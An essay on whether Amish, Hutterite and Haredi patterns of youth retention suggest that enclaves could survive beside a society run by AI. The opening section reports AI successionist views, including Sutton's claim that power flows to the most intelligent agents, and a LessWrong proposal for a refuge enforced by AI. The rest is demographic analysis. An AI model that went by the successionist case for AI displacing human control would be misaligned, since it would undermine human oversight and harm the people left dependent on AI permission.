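# Whether low-technology communities could keep their young beside an AI society

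## The communities, and the question an AI society raises

Several religious communities in North America, Israel and elsewhere live apart from the society around them, follow their own rules and decline much of what that society offers. The best known are the Amish, who drive horses and buggies through counties full of cars. Such communities, called enclaves, attract few outsiders, so they last only if enough of their children stay as adults.

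Some people expect, and a few hope, that AI systems will come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. People who objected to such an AI society might ask to live apart from it. If the AI systems agreed and left them in peace, would their children and grandchildren stay? The founders would have chosen the enclave knowing what they gave up, but their children would grow up there without having chosen it, beside a society that might offer far more wealth, better health and longer lives. No one has observed an AI society or an enclave next to one. The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim provide the nearest evidence, and any conclusion drawn from them about an AI society is an inference.

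### Who would hand over the world, and who would live apart

Most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a subculture that rejects this aim. Its members, called AI successionists, regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world to it even if humans died out. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds symposia on a "worthy successor". In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part, he describes an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast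 as possible, even at humanity's expense. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold such views but that those who do have influential jobs. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium that Vox's reporter visited.

Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, bases his argument more on prediction than on preference. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and recommends meeting it with courage and pride. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the four premises he gave in a speech: the world has no global consensus, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass present human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most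 intelligent agents. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. If his fourth premise is true, a community that hopes to live apart would exist by permission of the AI systems, and its future would depend heavily on their leaving objectors in peace.

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a refuge for dissenters. "Fooming" is slang for runaway self-improvement by an AI system, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The post expects fooming to go badly, but asks whoever starts it anyway to let every living person move to a world without AGI. The refuge would be a whole galaxy, where some AI would remain only to enforce the ban on AI. Newcomers would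 wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect them, and they probably could not see what happened there either.

This arrangement would keep the young from leaving for the AI society, which would be out of sight and out of reach. Children born there would have had no say, since the offer goes to people alive at the time of the choice. One reply to the post objects that humanity would split into separate galaxies according to how much AI each person wants, and asks for something between perfect isolation and compulsory participation. An enclave on Earth would be a compromise of that kind, but the AI society would again be close enough for the young to join.

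The idea of setting such places aside predates the present debate. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that a rapidly changing society would need "enclaves of the past", communities that deliberately limit turnover, novelty and choice, and he gave the Amish villages of Pennsylvania as an example. He was writing about the harm people suffer from too much change in too short a time, not about AI, and he meant the enclaves chiefly as refuges where people could recover for weeks, months or even years. Newspapers would appear weekly, radio and television would broadcast for a few hours a day if at all, and few vehicles would have access, but emergency health services would run at the highest standard that technology permits.

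Toffler also wanted the larger society to subsidise these places as insurance against the irreversible mistakes a fast-moving society might make. He imagined a popular food additive that turned out to have effects like those of thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. People who had avoided the additive would still be there to help society recover. An AI society might have the same reason to protect an enclave, and even to subsidise it, though this is an inference from his argument. The insurance would be worth little if the enclave also depended on AI.

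His category includes both the Amish and Williamsburg, Virginia, where staff simulate the past for visitors. He also foresaw a career of "historical simulant" for people who would live as their ancestors had. Unlike places staffed this way, an Amish settlement has to raise its next generation rather than hire it.

### Three communities that raise their own members

The Amish are Anabaptists, whose tradition began as a sixteenth-century Protestant movement that baptised adults instead of infants. They are named after Jakob Ammann, whose followers separated from other Swiss and Alsatian Anabaptists in 1693, and they began to settle in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), compiled by researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, puts the Amish population of the United States and Canada at 421,200 adults and children in June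 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026), a commentary on the same figures, counts 728 settlements, 43 of them new in the latest listing. Each congregation has about 20 to 40 households.

Amish families have five or more children on average. Children become church members only when they are baptized as young adults, after Rumspringa, the years from about age 16 when Amish youth have more freedom and decide whether to join. The Young Center estimates that 85 percent or more do join, and it attributes almost all Amish growth to births within the community.

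The Hutterites are also Anabaptists, and are an older group. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hutterites in Canada* dates them to 1528, when about 200 German-speaking refugees from persecution set up a communal society in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic. Jacob Hutter led them in their early years. Further persecution drove their descendants through Hungary, Romania and Russia to the United States, where they founded three colonies in South Dakota in the 1870s. During the First World War, hostility to these German-speaking pacifists led many to move to Canada. Alberta restricted their land purchases from 1942 to 1972.

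The Young Center has also counted the Hutterites, using a directory they published in 2024. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 58,392 people in 544 North American colonies, almost three in four of them in Canada. A colony traditionally has between 75 and 150 people. When it nears 150, it buys land for a second colony, and about half the members move there. One branch, the Lehrerleut, casts lots to decide who goes. Hutterite women once averaged more than ten births each, but by 1990 the average was 4.8. Steven Nolt, who directs the Young Center, says Hutterite families remain smaller than Amish ones. Children raised in a colony become full members through adult baptism, as among the Amish. Baptised men aged 20 and over form the assembly that decides the colony's important business.

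The Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox Jewish, movement took shape in central and eastern Europe in the nineteenth century, among rabbis and congregations who resisted secular education, religious reform and assimilation. Large communities now live in Israel and the United States. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts Israel's Haredi population at about 1,452,350, or 14.3 percent of the country. Haredi women in Israel had an average of 6.5 births each in 2021–2023, down from 7.5 in 2003–2005, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women. More than half of Haredim in Israel are under 20.

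Haredi children are considered members of the community from birth, without baptism. They attend its schools and marry young, at about 23 for men and 22 for women. Adults remain members by continuing to live as Haredim among Haredim. As a result, researchers disagree on how many Haredim there are. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports a different estimate, from the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs, of 1.26 million in late 2024, with 6.1 children per woman. A year's growth at the 4.2 percent that Cahaner and Malach give would close only slightly more than a quarter of the gap between the two totals. The rest must come from differences in method, and probably from differences over whom to count as Haredi.

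### What each community refuses

Of these groups, only the Amish have turned down modern technology in any strict sense, though discussions of living apart from AI tend to treat them all as if they had. Each Amish congregation has an Ordnung, a set of rules on dress, technology and conduct. The limits vary between affiliations, which are groups of similarly strict congregations. The common marker is the horse and buggy, which the Young Center uses to decide whom to count, but other practices vary a good deal. Even some congregations of the New Order, one of the more permissive affiliations, keep the buggy, while a reader of Amish America reports that those in Bolivia use grid electricity and drive tractors with rubber tyres.

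The Hutterites reject private property. Their colonies own land, buildings and equipment in common and run highly mechanised farms. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, Hutterites held 1.9 percent of Manitoba's farmland in 1991 but kept more than a quarter of its laying hens and 35 percent of its hogs. Many colonies have computers in their classrooms. Some ban television, mobile phones or the internet, while others allow them with restrictions. The encyclopedia attributes the group's survival to holding firmly to its beliefs, dialect and colony schools while adopting what it needs from modern society for its economic and social well-being.

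Haredim mainly refuse secular schooling and outside media, though not uniformly. Only 16 percent of Haredi boys take any of Israel's matriculation exams, the school-leaving tests that open the way to university, compared with 77 percent of Haredi girls and 86 percent of pupils in state and state-religious schools. The girls' share is higher because women commonly earn the household's living while many men study religious texts full time. Internet use among Haredi adults has risen from about 28 percent in 2008 to 69 percent now, compared with 94 percent among other Jews in Israel. Haredim accept modern medicine, and Cahaner and Malach name it and modern living standards among the causes of the community's rapid growth.

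These differences limit what each group can show about an enclave beside an AI society. The Amish provide evidence on whether young people will accept having fewer machines than their neighbours. The Hutterites are closer to a colony that let AI run its barns but kept it out of family and religious life. The Haredim are closer to a community that accepted AI medicine but refused AI teachers and entertainment. All three parallels are conjectures, and the last two enclaves might not be what many objectors to AI have in mind.

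### Retention, defection and survival

The retention rate is the share of children raised in a community who belong to it as adults. Defection, a term that implies no blame here, means leaving the community for good, before or after formal membership. Among the Amish, a baptised member who leaves may be shunned, meaning that those who remain limit social contact with them, but someone who was never baptised ordinarily is not.

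The retention rate also depends on when it is measured. The Young Center defines its rate by the children who join the church as young adults. Suppose that of the 85 who joined, five left in their thirties. Retention at baptism would still be 85 percent, but lifetime retention would be 80. Where no ceremony marks membership, researchers have to choose whether to classify people by upbringing or by present identity, and the results can differ widely. For example, Cahaner and Malach write that most of the army recruits whom official figures class as Haredim no longer identify as ultra-Orthodox.

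Survival needs a more careful definition, since a population can survive without its way of life. The population survives if, generations later, the community still has members and is not dying out. The way of life survives if those members still keep the refusals that set them apart. Amish America describes how one could survive without the other in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the largest Amish settlement, with 45,575 people. Its church has lately split into several factions, some much more progressive than others. If one of these took up the motor vehicle, its members would drop out of the Young Center's total, even if none had died, moved away or lost their faith. The Amish total is therefore a count of people who keep a practice, and its growth is evidence that both the population and the way of life have lasted.

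Cahaner and Malach's Haredi total, by contrast, includes both the 69 percent who use the internet and the 31 percent who do not, so a rising total could conceal a change in how people live. Whether it does depends on what counts as the way of life. If abstaining from the internet was only a means of protecting piety and study, the community may have lost little. The fairest test is probably whether a community still refuses what it considers most important to refuse. For example, private bank accounts would threaten the Hutterite way of life, but a new combine harvester does not.

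An enclave of objectors to AI would exist mainly to refuse AI. It might keep nearly all its children by admitting AI doctors, then AI tutors, then AI managers for its farms. Its population would then survive, but the enclave would gradually lose its reason to exist. The LessWrong author met the same difficulty when describing the hypothetical AGI-free galaxy. The author listed services that AI systems might provide there, including making death largely optional, and warned that each would greatly change human life.

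## How many of the young must stay

An enclave can lose some of its young in every generation and still grow if its families are large enough. Whether it grows depends mainly on family size and retention rate.

### The break-even rule

Let n be the average number of children a woman has who live to adulthood, counting women who have none, and let r be the retention rate, the share of those children who stay. About half the children are girls, so the average woman has n × r / 2 daughters who stay. If men stay at the same rate, the community grows or shrinks by this factor each generation. Its size stays constant when the factor is 1, so the break-even retention rate is 2 / n.

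| Children per woman | Break-even retention | Factor per generation if 85% stay | Factor per generation if 50% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 2.55 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 40% | 2.13 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.28 | 0.75 |
| 2.1 | 95% | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Few children in North America or Israel now die young, so births per woman can stand in for n. The break-even share is about 31 percent for Israel's Haredim, who have 6.5 births per woman, and about 42 percent for the Hutterites, who have 4.8. The Hutterite share was below 20 percent before their births fell, so the colonies now have to keep more than twice as large a share of their children as they did then to avoid shrinking.

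A community of 400,000 people, slightly smaller than the Amish today, with six children per woman would grow 2.55 times larger each generation if 85 percent of its young stayed. After five generations, or about 150 years, it would have about 43 million people. If only 20 percent stayed, each generation would be 0.6 times the size of the last. The community would fall to 240,000 after one generation and 144,000 after two, but would still have about 31,000 people after five. Neither projection is a forecast, because retention and birth rates both change over so long a period.

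### Checking the rule against the Amish

The 85 percent case can be compared with measured Amish growth. The Young Center reports that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. If T is the length of a generation, roughly the average age of mothers at a birth, then a population that grows by a factor of n × r / 2 per generation has a doubling time of T × log 2 / log (n × r / 2).

Recent work provides both n and T. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimates births in two independent ways. One uses likely Amish households in a large Census Bureau survey, identified mainly by the Pennsylvania Dutch language, and the other uses 71 directories that Amish communities publish about themselves. Both methods give just over six children per woman. The directory counts of births by mother's age imply that women are about 30 on average when they give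 birth. In an interview with Penn State, his university, Cory Anderson gave a retention rate of about 85 percent, in line with the Young Center's. With six children, 85 percent retention and a 30-year generation, the formula gives a doubling time of 22 years.

The Young Center's growth figure for 2017 to 2026, 32 percent, implies a doubling time of just over 22 years. That is longer than the reported 20 years, but 20 is a round figure. In the last of those years the population grew by 10,245 people. At that percentage rate it would double in 28 years, though a single year is weak evidence.

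Joseph Donnermeyer, a rural sociologist, thought the usual estimates of how fast the Amish population doubles were poorly documented and made his own. For *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* (2015), he used the year-end reports that local correspondents send to *The Diary*, an Amish monthly. From nearly 300 settlements he collected 673 pairs of household counts taken one year apart, and calculated a doubling time of 20.5 years. Estimates for individual years ranged from 18 to 25. He warned that shrinking settlements may be less likely to send in reports, in which case the true doubling time is longer. In *How Do I Count Thee?* (2021), most of his measures came within a few years of 20.

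The match depends on family size. Steven Nolt, quoted in WYSU's *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy*, gives six to seven children and a retention rate of nearly 90 percent, which would double the population in about 19 years. With five children and 85 percent retention, doubling would take about 28 years. The Young Center's "five or more" must therefore be closer to six, since with five the Amish would have had to keep almost every child to grow as fast as they did.

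The demographer Lyman Stone, who later helped compare the survey with the directories, had already worked backwards from growth to births in Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018). For a population to roughly double each generation, women must have an average of at least 4.2 children if everyone stays, and he estimated 5.5 to 6.5 if a quarter leave. Records from Geauga County, Ohio, showed more than seven for women born in the first half of the twentieth century and fewer for those born later. The rule is crude, but it is roughly right for the Amish.

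### Gains and losses outside the formula

The formula leaves out converts, who add very few members to the Amish. Amish America's *Study* describes how Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched the directories, which cover about 90 percent of the Amish, for people who had grown up outside and joined as adults. They looked for unusual surnames and asked two converts to fill the gaps. They found 154 people who had joined over most of a century: 22 couples, 64 single men and 46 single women. That was 0.146 percent of the baptised members alive in 2010. They left out people from closely related groups, such as Amish Mennonites, but expected these to be no more numerous. In the example above, a community that kept 20 percent of its young would need 160,000 converts in the first generation alone to hold its numbers steady.

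An enclave of objectors to AI might attract more converts. Of the 154, 24 joined a small network of churches in Maine that worship in English rather than German, and Anderson and Thiehoff concluded that more welcoming churches could raise the rate of conversion. But they also noted that many converts later left and that converts' children had a high risk of leaving. The founders of a new enclave would all be converts in this sense. If the Amish pattern carried over, retention would be lowest among the first children born there, though this is a guess from a very small group.

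Some members leave after baptism. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* reports that few Amish do, though rates vary by community. A couple who leave usually take their younger children, who are gone before they are old enough to be counted as having stayed or left. If one couple in ten left early enough to take all their children, break-even retention for a community with six children per woman would rise from 33 to 37 percent. The loss could be much larger if the society outside offered adults many extra years of life.

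Men and women may also leave at different rates. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, found no difference in the Geauga settlement, where 8.5 percent of adult sons and 8.0 percent of adult daughters were no longer Amish. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, men were about twice as likely as women to leave. An imbalance has little effect when losses are this small, but it would matter a great deal if most of the young left. Suppose each couple has six children and 40 percent stay overall, which is above break-even, but 80 percent of the men leave and only 40 percent of the women. Of three sons and three daughters, an average of 0.6 men and 1.8 women remain. In a monogamous community that does not marry outsiders, the number of men then limits the number of couples, which falls by two-fifths in a generation.

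Land eventually limits growth. Greksa and Korbin estimate that an Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, whereas a man who works for wages needs only two to four, to graze the family's horses. Between 1973 and 1993, the number of farmers in the Geauga settlement rose only from 260 to 269, while farmers' share of household heads fell from 31 to 17 percent. The settlement kept growing because most of its men took other work, much of it in factories and construction.

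At current household sizes, the 43 million people in the projection would need about 410 million acres if every household farmed 50 acres, and about 25 million if every household had three. The Amish have made room for their children partly by working in the surrounding economy, but an AI society might have little use for human labour. An enclave beside one might then have to feed its people from its own land. In that case, land would limit its size long before its birth rate did, making rapid growth harder to sustain, though this is conjecture.

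### Why small communities can die out above break-even

The formula describes averages, and a community of a few families can differ greatly from the average. A branching process, the standard model for this problem, tracks each woman's line of descendants separately and treats every outcome as random.

Suppose every woman in the community has exactly six children who grow up. Each child is a girl with probability one half, and each girl stays, and marries inside, with probability r. Let q be the probability that one woman's line of daughters, granddaughters and so on eventually ends. A particular child fails to continue the line in one of two ways: the child is not a daughter who stays, which has probability 1 − r / 2, or she is one but her own line later ends, which has probability (r / 2) × q. The line ends only if all six children fail, so

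q = (1 − r / 2 + (r / 2) × q)^6.

The chance that a line ends is the smallest q between 0 and 1 that satisfies the equation. If r is at or below break-even, q is 1 and every line eventually ends. Above break-even, q is less than 1 but still positive. At 40 percent retention the average community grows by a fifth each generation, yet q is about 0.63. The woman has a 26 percent chance (0.8 to the sixth power) of having no daughter who stays.

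A community founded by several couples dies out only if every couple's line does, so if the lines are independent, its chance of extinction is q raised to the power of the number of couples. At 40 percent retention, that chance is about 10 percent for five couples and 1 percent for ten. At 35 percent, just above break-even, it is about 55 percent for five couples and 31 percent for ten, but only about 0.3 percent for fifty. Random variation is a serious danger only to communities that are both small and close to break-even.

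The independence assumption is too optimistic, because brothers and sisters influence one another. In the Geauga settlement, Greksa and Korbin found that 8.3 percent of adult children were no longer Amish. Families averaged between five and six adult children, so if each child had left independently, well over 30 percent of families would have lost at least one. Only 22 percent did, so the losses were concentrated in fewer families. In the extreme case, where all six children stay or leave together, the chance of extinction for five couples at 40 percent retention rises from 10 percent to about 45 percent.

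Finding a partner is also harder when few young people stay. If ten stay, a chance imbalance between men and women will leave two or three without a spouse on average, even before siblings and close cousins are ruled out. Among a hundred, it will leave about eight. Young people who cannot marry at home have a strong reason to leave, which reduces the choice for those who remain.

Amish settlements fail far more often than the branching process predicts. Nolt told WYSU that a new settlement might begin with five to seven households. At 85 percent retention, five couples would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying out through the independent choices of their children. But in Amish America's *“Extinct” Amish Communities*, Donnermeyer counts 167 failures against 801 settlements founded since the 1950s, about 21 percent. The 270 settlements that have failed since the eighteenth century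 lasted 18.5 years on average, less than one generation. Most of them cannot have run out of descendants, so something must have affected all the families at once.

The Amish historian David Luthy, in a list Donnermeyer reproduces, gives reasons settlements fail that include poor land, conflicts with school laws, a lack of families, the absence of an ordained minister and disputes within the church. A quarrel can do more damage than decades of ordinary defection. Greksa and Korbin cite a study of a small, faction-ridden settlement in Illinois where 51 percent of adults left the church between 1936 and 1966. The study covered only 36 families, and if they averaged six children, enough would still have stayed to replace their parents. But if a community of that size splits in two, each half may have too few households to support a minister or find spouses for its young. Defection may also have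 contributed to the end of the settlement at Le Raysville, Pennsylvania, in 2021, after 55 years. Donnermeyer names heavy traffic from gas drilling as a main reason, and a local reader adds that whole families had left the church, sometimes with two or three siblings going at once, and had stayed in town.

When an Amish settlement fails, its members can usually move to another. New settlements also depend on people moving in from other settlements to grow. Donnermeyer found that settlements founded since 2000 doubled their households in about eight years, much too fast for births alone, while those founded before 1980 took about 35. Other settlements can also keep a dying one going. When Plain City, Ohio, had dwindled to a few elderly widows, other settlements occasionally sent a vanload of people to hold a church service there. A single enclave with no sister communities would have none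 of this help, so a dispute or bad location that would only scatter an Amish settlement's members could end the enclave's way of life. If the Amish experience is a guide, several linked enclaves would be safer than one of the same total size.

### What large families make possible

If a community is large enough to escape these dangers, the share of its young it can lose depends on how many children its women have. With six children per woman, it can lose almost two-thirds of each generation without shrinking, and with five, nearly 60 percent. The Amish lose about 15 percent, well below the level at which they would shrink. With three children per woman, a community that lost half its young would shrink by a quarter each generation.

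Objectors to AI who founded an enclave might well keep the family size of the society they came from. American women now average about 1.66 children, according to Stone and colleagues. At that rate, a community of 400,000 would fall to about 158,000 after five generations even if every child stayed.

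## Rumspringa, baptism and the retention of the Amish

Amish retention depends mainly on a choice that every young Amish person makes: whether to accept baptism and join the church.

### From 16 to baptism

Amish children finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14. At about 16 they enter Rumspringa, which means "running around" in Pennsylvania German. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) describes them spending time with friends, usually other Amish, without supervision from parents or church. They may keep living at home.

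Many young Amish also start to work among outsiders. In the Geauga settlement, according to Greksa and Korbin, young men took factory jobs alongside non-Amish workers, and young women often worked outside the community until they married. Their contact with the surrounding society therefore grows just when they must decide whether to join the church.

Television has favoured dramatic versions of this period. In *Breaking Amish*, young people from Amish and Mennonite homes move suddenly to large cities, where producers stage situations such as a visit to New York's Museum of Sex. The sociologist Caroline Faulkner contrasts this with her own interviews in *Why do Amish people leave their communities?* Most of the former Amish she interviewed had stayed close to their home communities when they left, and some had not even moved out of the family home. Her interviewees had difficulty finding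 housing, earning a living and deciding whether to study further. These preliminary results came from volunteers who had left, so they cannot show how the majority who join the church spend their Rumspringa.

Wild behaviour does occur during Rumspringa, but it does not seem to lead to many departures. According to Amish America's *The Amish in Indiana* (2026), the youth of the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement have a longstanding reputation for wild behaviour and large parties, and the 2002 documentary *Devil's Playground* featured the settlement prominently. Yet by the 1960s, the last period for which Greksa and Korbin give a figure, the settlement was losing only about 5 percent of its children. Hickey reports that parents in the stricter affiliations allow more freedom during Rumspringa than parents in milder ones, and the stricter affiliations lose the fewest.

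Young Amish people decide whether to join the church in their late teens or early twenties, according to the Associated Press's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. They marry at around 21. Greksa and Korbin suspect that the choice of a spouse sometimes influences the decision to join, but they had no data to test this.

### What baptism changes

The church's rules make it easier to leave before baptism than after it. Young people who decline baptism give up the life they grew up with and can expect less contact with their family and neighbours, and less help from them. The church does not formally punish them, because they never promised to obey it. A baptised member who leaves has broken what the community regards as a commitment for life, and the church responds with excommunication and shunning, which Greksa and Korbin write often isolate the person completely.

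How much easier it is to leave before baptism than after depends on the family and the affiliation. Faulkner met people who had left after baptism and somehow avoided shunning, people who had been shunned by the church but stayed close to their families, and people who had never joined but still had very strained relations at home. A reader who knows many Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest affiliations, replied that Swartzentruber families may shun a child who never joined the church.

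Evidence from Lancaster County suggests that shunning can matter less than its reputation implies. For *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (1980), Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler interviewed Amish mothers there in 1976 about all their grown children. Of the 38 children who had left the Amish, 13 (34 percent) saw their mother at least once a week, compared with 41 percent of those who had stayed. But those who had stayed were younger and lived closer. If they had matched the leavers in age and distance, only about 25 percent would have seen her that often. The researchers concluded that shunning was not important in these families.

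Their numbers are small, and the 38 probably include some who left before baptism and so never faced shunning. Leavers could also drive, which makes visiting easier. Most people who left the Lancaster Amish joined a more progressive Amish-Mennonite church, so their beliefs had not changed much. Someone who left for a city, as in *Breaking Amish*, might have had a colder reception.

Hickey compares the Amish with the Quakers, who in the early nineteenth century also dressed plainly, spoke distinctively and expelled members who broke their rules. Quaker children were members by birth, had no trial period outside the community's authority and never had to commit themselves as adults. Many expelled Quakers kept close ties with their old communities and found that they had lost little. In Hickey's view, the Quakers should have been more lenient with the young and stricter with those who left.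 Their communities either relaxed their rules or died out.

The comparison is suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of Rumspringa or baptism. Hickey notes that Quakers differed less from their neighbours than the Amish do now, and that a trial period and adult baptism might not have helped the Quakers keep many more of their young.

### Counting the leavers in Geauga

The most detailed published count comes from Greksa and Korbin's study of Geauga, which used the settlement's 1993 directory. Amish directories list households and report where a couple's grown children are. This one covered 1,631 families, 674 of which had at least one child aged 18 or over. Those families had 3,768 adult children in total, of whom 83.3 percent were Amish and living in the settlement, 8.5 percent were Amish and living elsewhere, and 8.3 percent were no longer Amish.

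Greksa and Korbin were confident about 71 percent of the people they counted as having left. In some of these cases, the parents had stated that their child was no longer Amish. In others, the parents had given a local address but no status, and the child did not appear among the settlement's Amish households. The remaining 29 percent had neither a status nor an entry in the directory, so some may have been Amish in another settlement. If all of them were, the share who had left would fall from 8.3 to about 6 percent. The directory did not show whether people had left before or after baptism, so Greksa and Korbin counted both groups as having left the church.

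The overall share conceals a large change between generations. Greksa and Korbin gave separate figures for men and women, which were nearly the same except among those born from 1948 to 1957, when 13 percent of men and 9 percent of women left. Adding the two together gives:

| Year of birth | Adult children | No longer Amish | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 181 | 57 | 31% |
| 1938–1947 | 467 | 81 | 17% |
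| 1948–1957 | 785 | 87 | 11% |
| 1958–1967 | 1,036 | 51 | 5% |

Defection fell by more than four-fifths in three decades, while farming gave way to wage work and the surrounding society grew much richer. The children not in the table were mostly under 25, and fewer than 3 percent of them had left. Many had not yet decided whether to stay, so the overall figure of 8.3 percent understates how many eventually leave.

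The two ends of the table are less reliable than the middle. The oldest group has 181 people whose parents were still listed in 1993, when most of those parents must have been in their late seventies or older. They probably came from only a few dozen families, and a single family with six children who left would have added three percentage points. This clustering could explain part of the gap between 31 and 5 percent, but not most of it.

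The youngest group, born from 1958 to 1967, were only 25 to 35 when the directory appeared, and some may have left since. Greksa and Korbin argue that few departures were still to come, because most people who leave do so as young adults. To match the previous group's losses, the youngest group would have had to lose more people after 1993 than it had lost by then.

Like the other directory studies, this one also omits the children of parents who themselves left.

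### The record elsewhere

Greksa and Korbin collected the rates that other researchers had found. Periods and methods differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Settlement | People counted | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Elkhart-LaGrange, Indiana | 1920 to 1969, start and end of the period | 18%, falling to 5% |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | 1900 to 1939, by birth | 18–24% |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Children of 61 women | under 10% |
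| Holmes, Ohio | Born 1935–1944 | 23% |
| Holmes, Ohio | Born 1945–1954 | 15% |
| Holmes, Ohio | 1953 to 1974 | 12% |
| A small settlement in Illinois | 1936 to 1966 | 51% |

The Illinois settlement is the one whose members had recently fallen out with one another. The 61 Lancaster women are probably the mothers Ericksen and colleagues interviewed in 1976, since 38 of those mothers' 385 grown children (9.9 percent) had left.

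Defection declined in the Elkhart-LaGrange and Holmes settlements, as it did in Geauga. The journalist Ellie Gardey Holmes (2025), in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, reports a case study cited by Steven Nolt in which retention rose from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90 percent in 2000. Cory Anderson, the demographer who gave Penn State the retention figure of about 85 percent for the Amish as a whole, added that even fewer seem to have left in recent years.

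Lancaster is the exception. Ericksen and colleagues used a family history, published in 1957, that gave the religion of most descendants of Christian Fisher, an Amish man born in 1757 from whom nearly all Lancaster Amish descend. Of 2,138 people with Amish parents, 22 percent had left the Amish. The rate was 28 percent for those born before 1880, fell to 18 percent for those born in the 1910s, and rose to 24 percent for those born in the 1930s. Ericksen and colleagues attributed the rise to the growing cost of farmland.

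That rise may be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted people with no recorded religion as having left, because Amish informants had told them that none of these people were Old Order Amish. Without them, the share who left rises from about 14 percent of people born in the 1910s to about 16 percent of those born in the 1930s. But Lancaster Amish men who checked and completed the entries for four birth years also found that the likelihood of remaining Amish had declined.

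The Lancaster and Geauga researchers also disagree about when people leave. In the Lancaster interviews, 14 percent of the children born from 1920 to 1939 had left, 11 percent of those born in the 1940s, and 3 percent of those born from 1950 to 1957. Ericksen and colleagues took this to mean that people keep leaving as they age, typically after marrying and starting to have children. Greksa and Korbin found the same pattern in Geauga and took it to mean that a smaller share of each generation had left than of the one before. A single survey or directory cannot show which reading is right, because the older people in it also belong to an earlier generation.

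The Fisher history gives a little evidence of how early people left. People born in the 1930s were between 18 and 27 when it appeared, and between a seventh and a quarter of them had already left the Amish, which means that many Lancaster leavers left young. The interviews would have missed many of these early leavers, because the researchers found each family through a child who was still Amish at marriage.

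A series of directories can settle the question because it records the same people from their twenties into middle age. *A Demographic Profile of the Elkhart-LaGrange Old Order Amish Settlement* (Meyers, 2022) uses eight of them to examine defection and retention together with migration, family size and the growth of work outside farming. Johns Hopkins University produced the first in 1970 for genetic research, and the Amish took over the work about ten years later. A generation's losses would keep mounting from one directory to the next if the Lancaster reading were right, but would level off by about the age of 30 if the Geauga reading were right.

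### Brothers, sisters and a few unlucky families

In Geauga, the best predictor of whether someone had left was whether their next older sibling had. Among second-born children whose older sibling had left, 24.5 percent left too, compared with 6.1 percent of those whose older sibling had stayed. That ratio of 4 was the smallest, and the gap widened among later-born children. Among seventh-born children the figures were 38.5 and 2.0 percent, a ratio of 19. The larger ratios are based on small numbers, with only 26 seventh-born children having a next older sibling who had left.

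Birth order itself made no difference, and neither did having a father who was a minister, deacon or bishop. About 19 percent of religious leaders' families had at least one child who did not stay Amish, compared with 23 percent of other families, a gap that chance could explain.

Greksa and Korbin offer two explanations for the sibling effect. A brother or sister who has left, particularly before baptism, can show a wavering younger sibling what life outside is like and perhaps that it is manageable. Or children of the same parents may be reacting in the same way to the same upbringing. If the first explanation is right, each departure makes the next more likely, and a community could lose young people faster if its leavers do well. Losses would stay within the same few families if upbringing is the cause. The directory data don't show which explanation is correct, and both may be.

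A small number of families account for much of the loss. Of the 148 families with at least one child who had left, 78 had lost only one, while 22 had lost four or more. Those 22 families had lost an average of 62 percent of their children. They were about 3 percent of the 674 families with grown children but produced 37 percent of all the leavers. Without them, defection in Geauga would have been about 5.5 percent instead of 8.3.

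Losses in Lancaster also show some clustering by family. Ericksen and colleagues found three families that had together lost 15 of their 21 grown children. Meyers concluded in the 1990s that losses in Elkhart-LaGrange were not concentrated in this way. But he also found that only 21 percent of families there had lost anyone, and Greksa and Korbin think that share is too small unless losses were clustered.

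Families that lost a child to the outside world were also about twice as likely to have a child who had moved to another Amish settlement (47 percent against 22). Greksa and Korbin suggest that both kinds of departure may reflect dissatisfaction with family, congregation or settlement, which some people resolve by moving and others by leaving the church. If so, other settlements keep some people Amish who would otherwise have left, and people in a single isolated enclave would not have that option. This last step is an inference that they did not test.

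### Does farming hold the young?

Many Amish, and many researchers, have believed that the family farm keeps children in the church. Lancaster supports this and Geauga does not.

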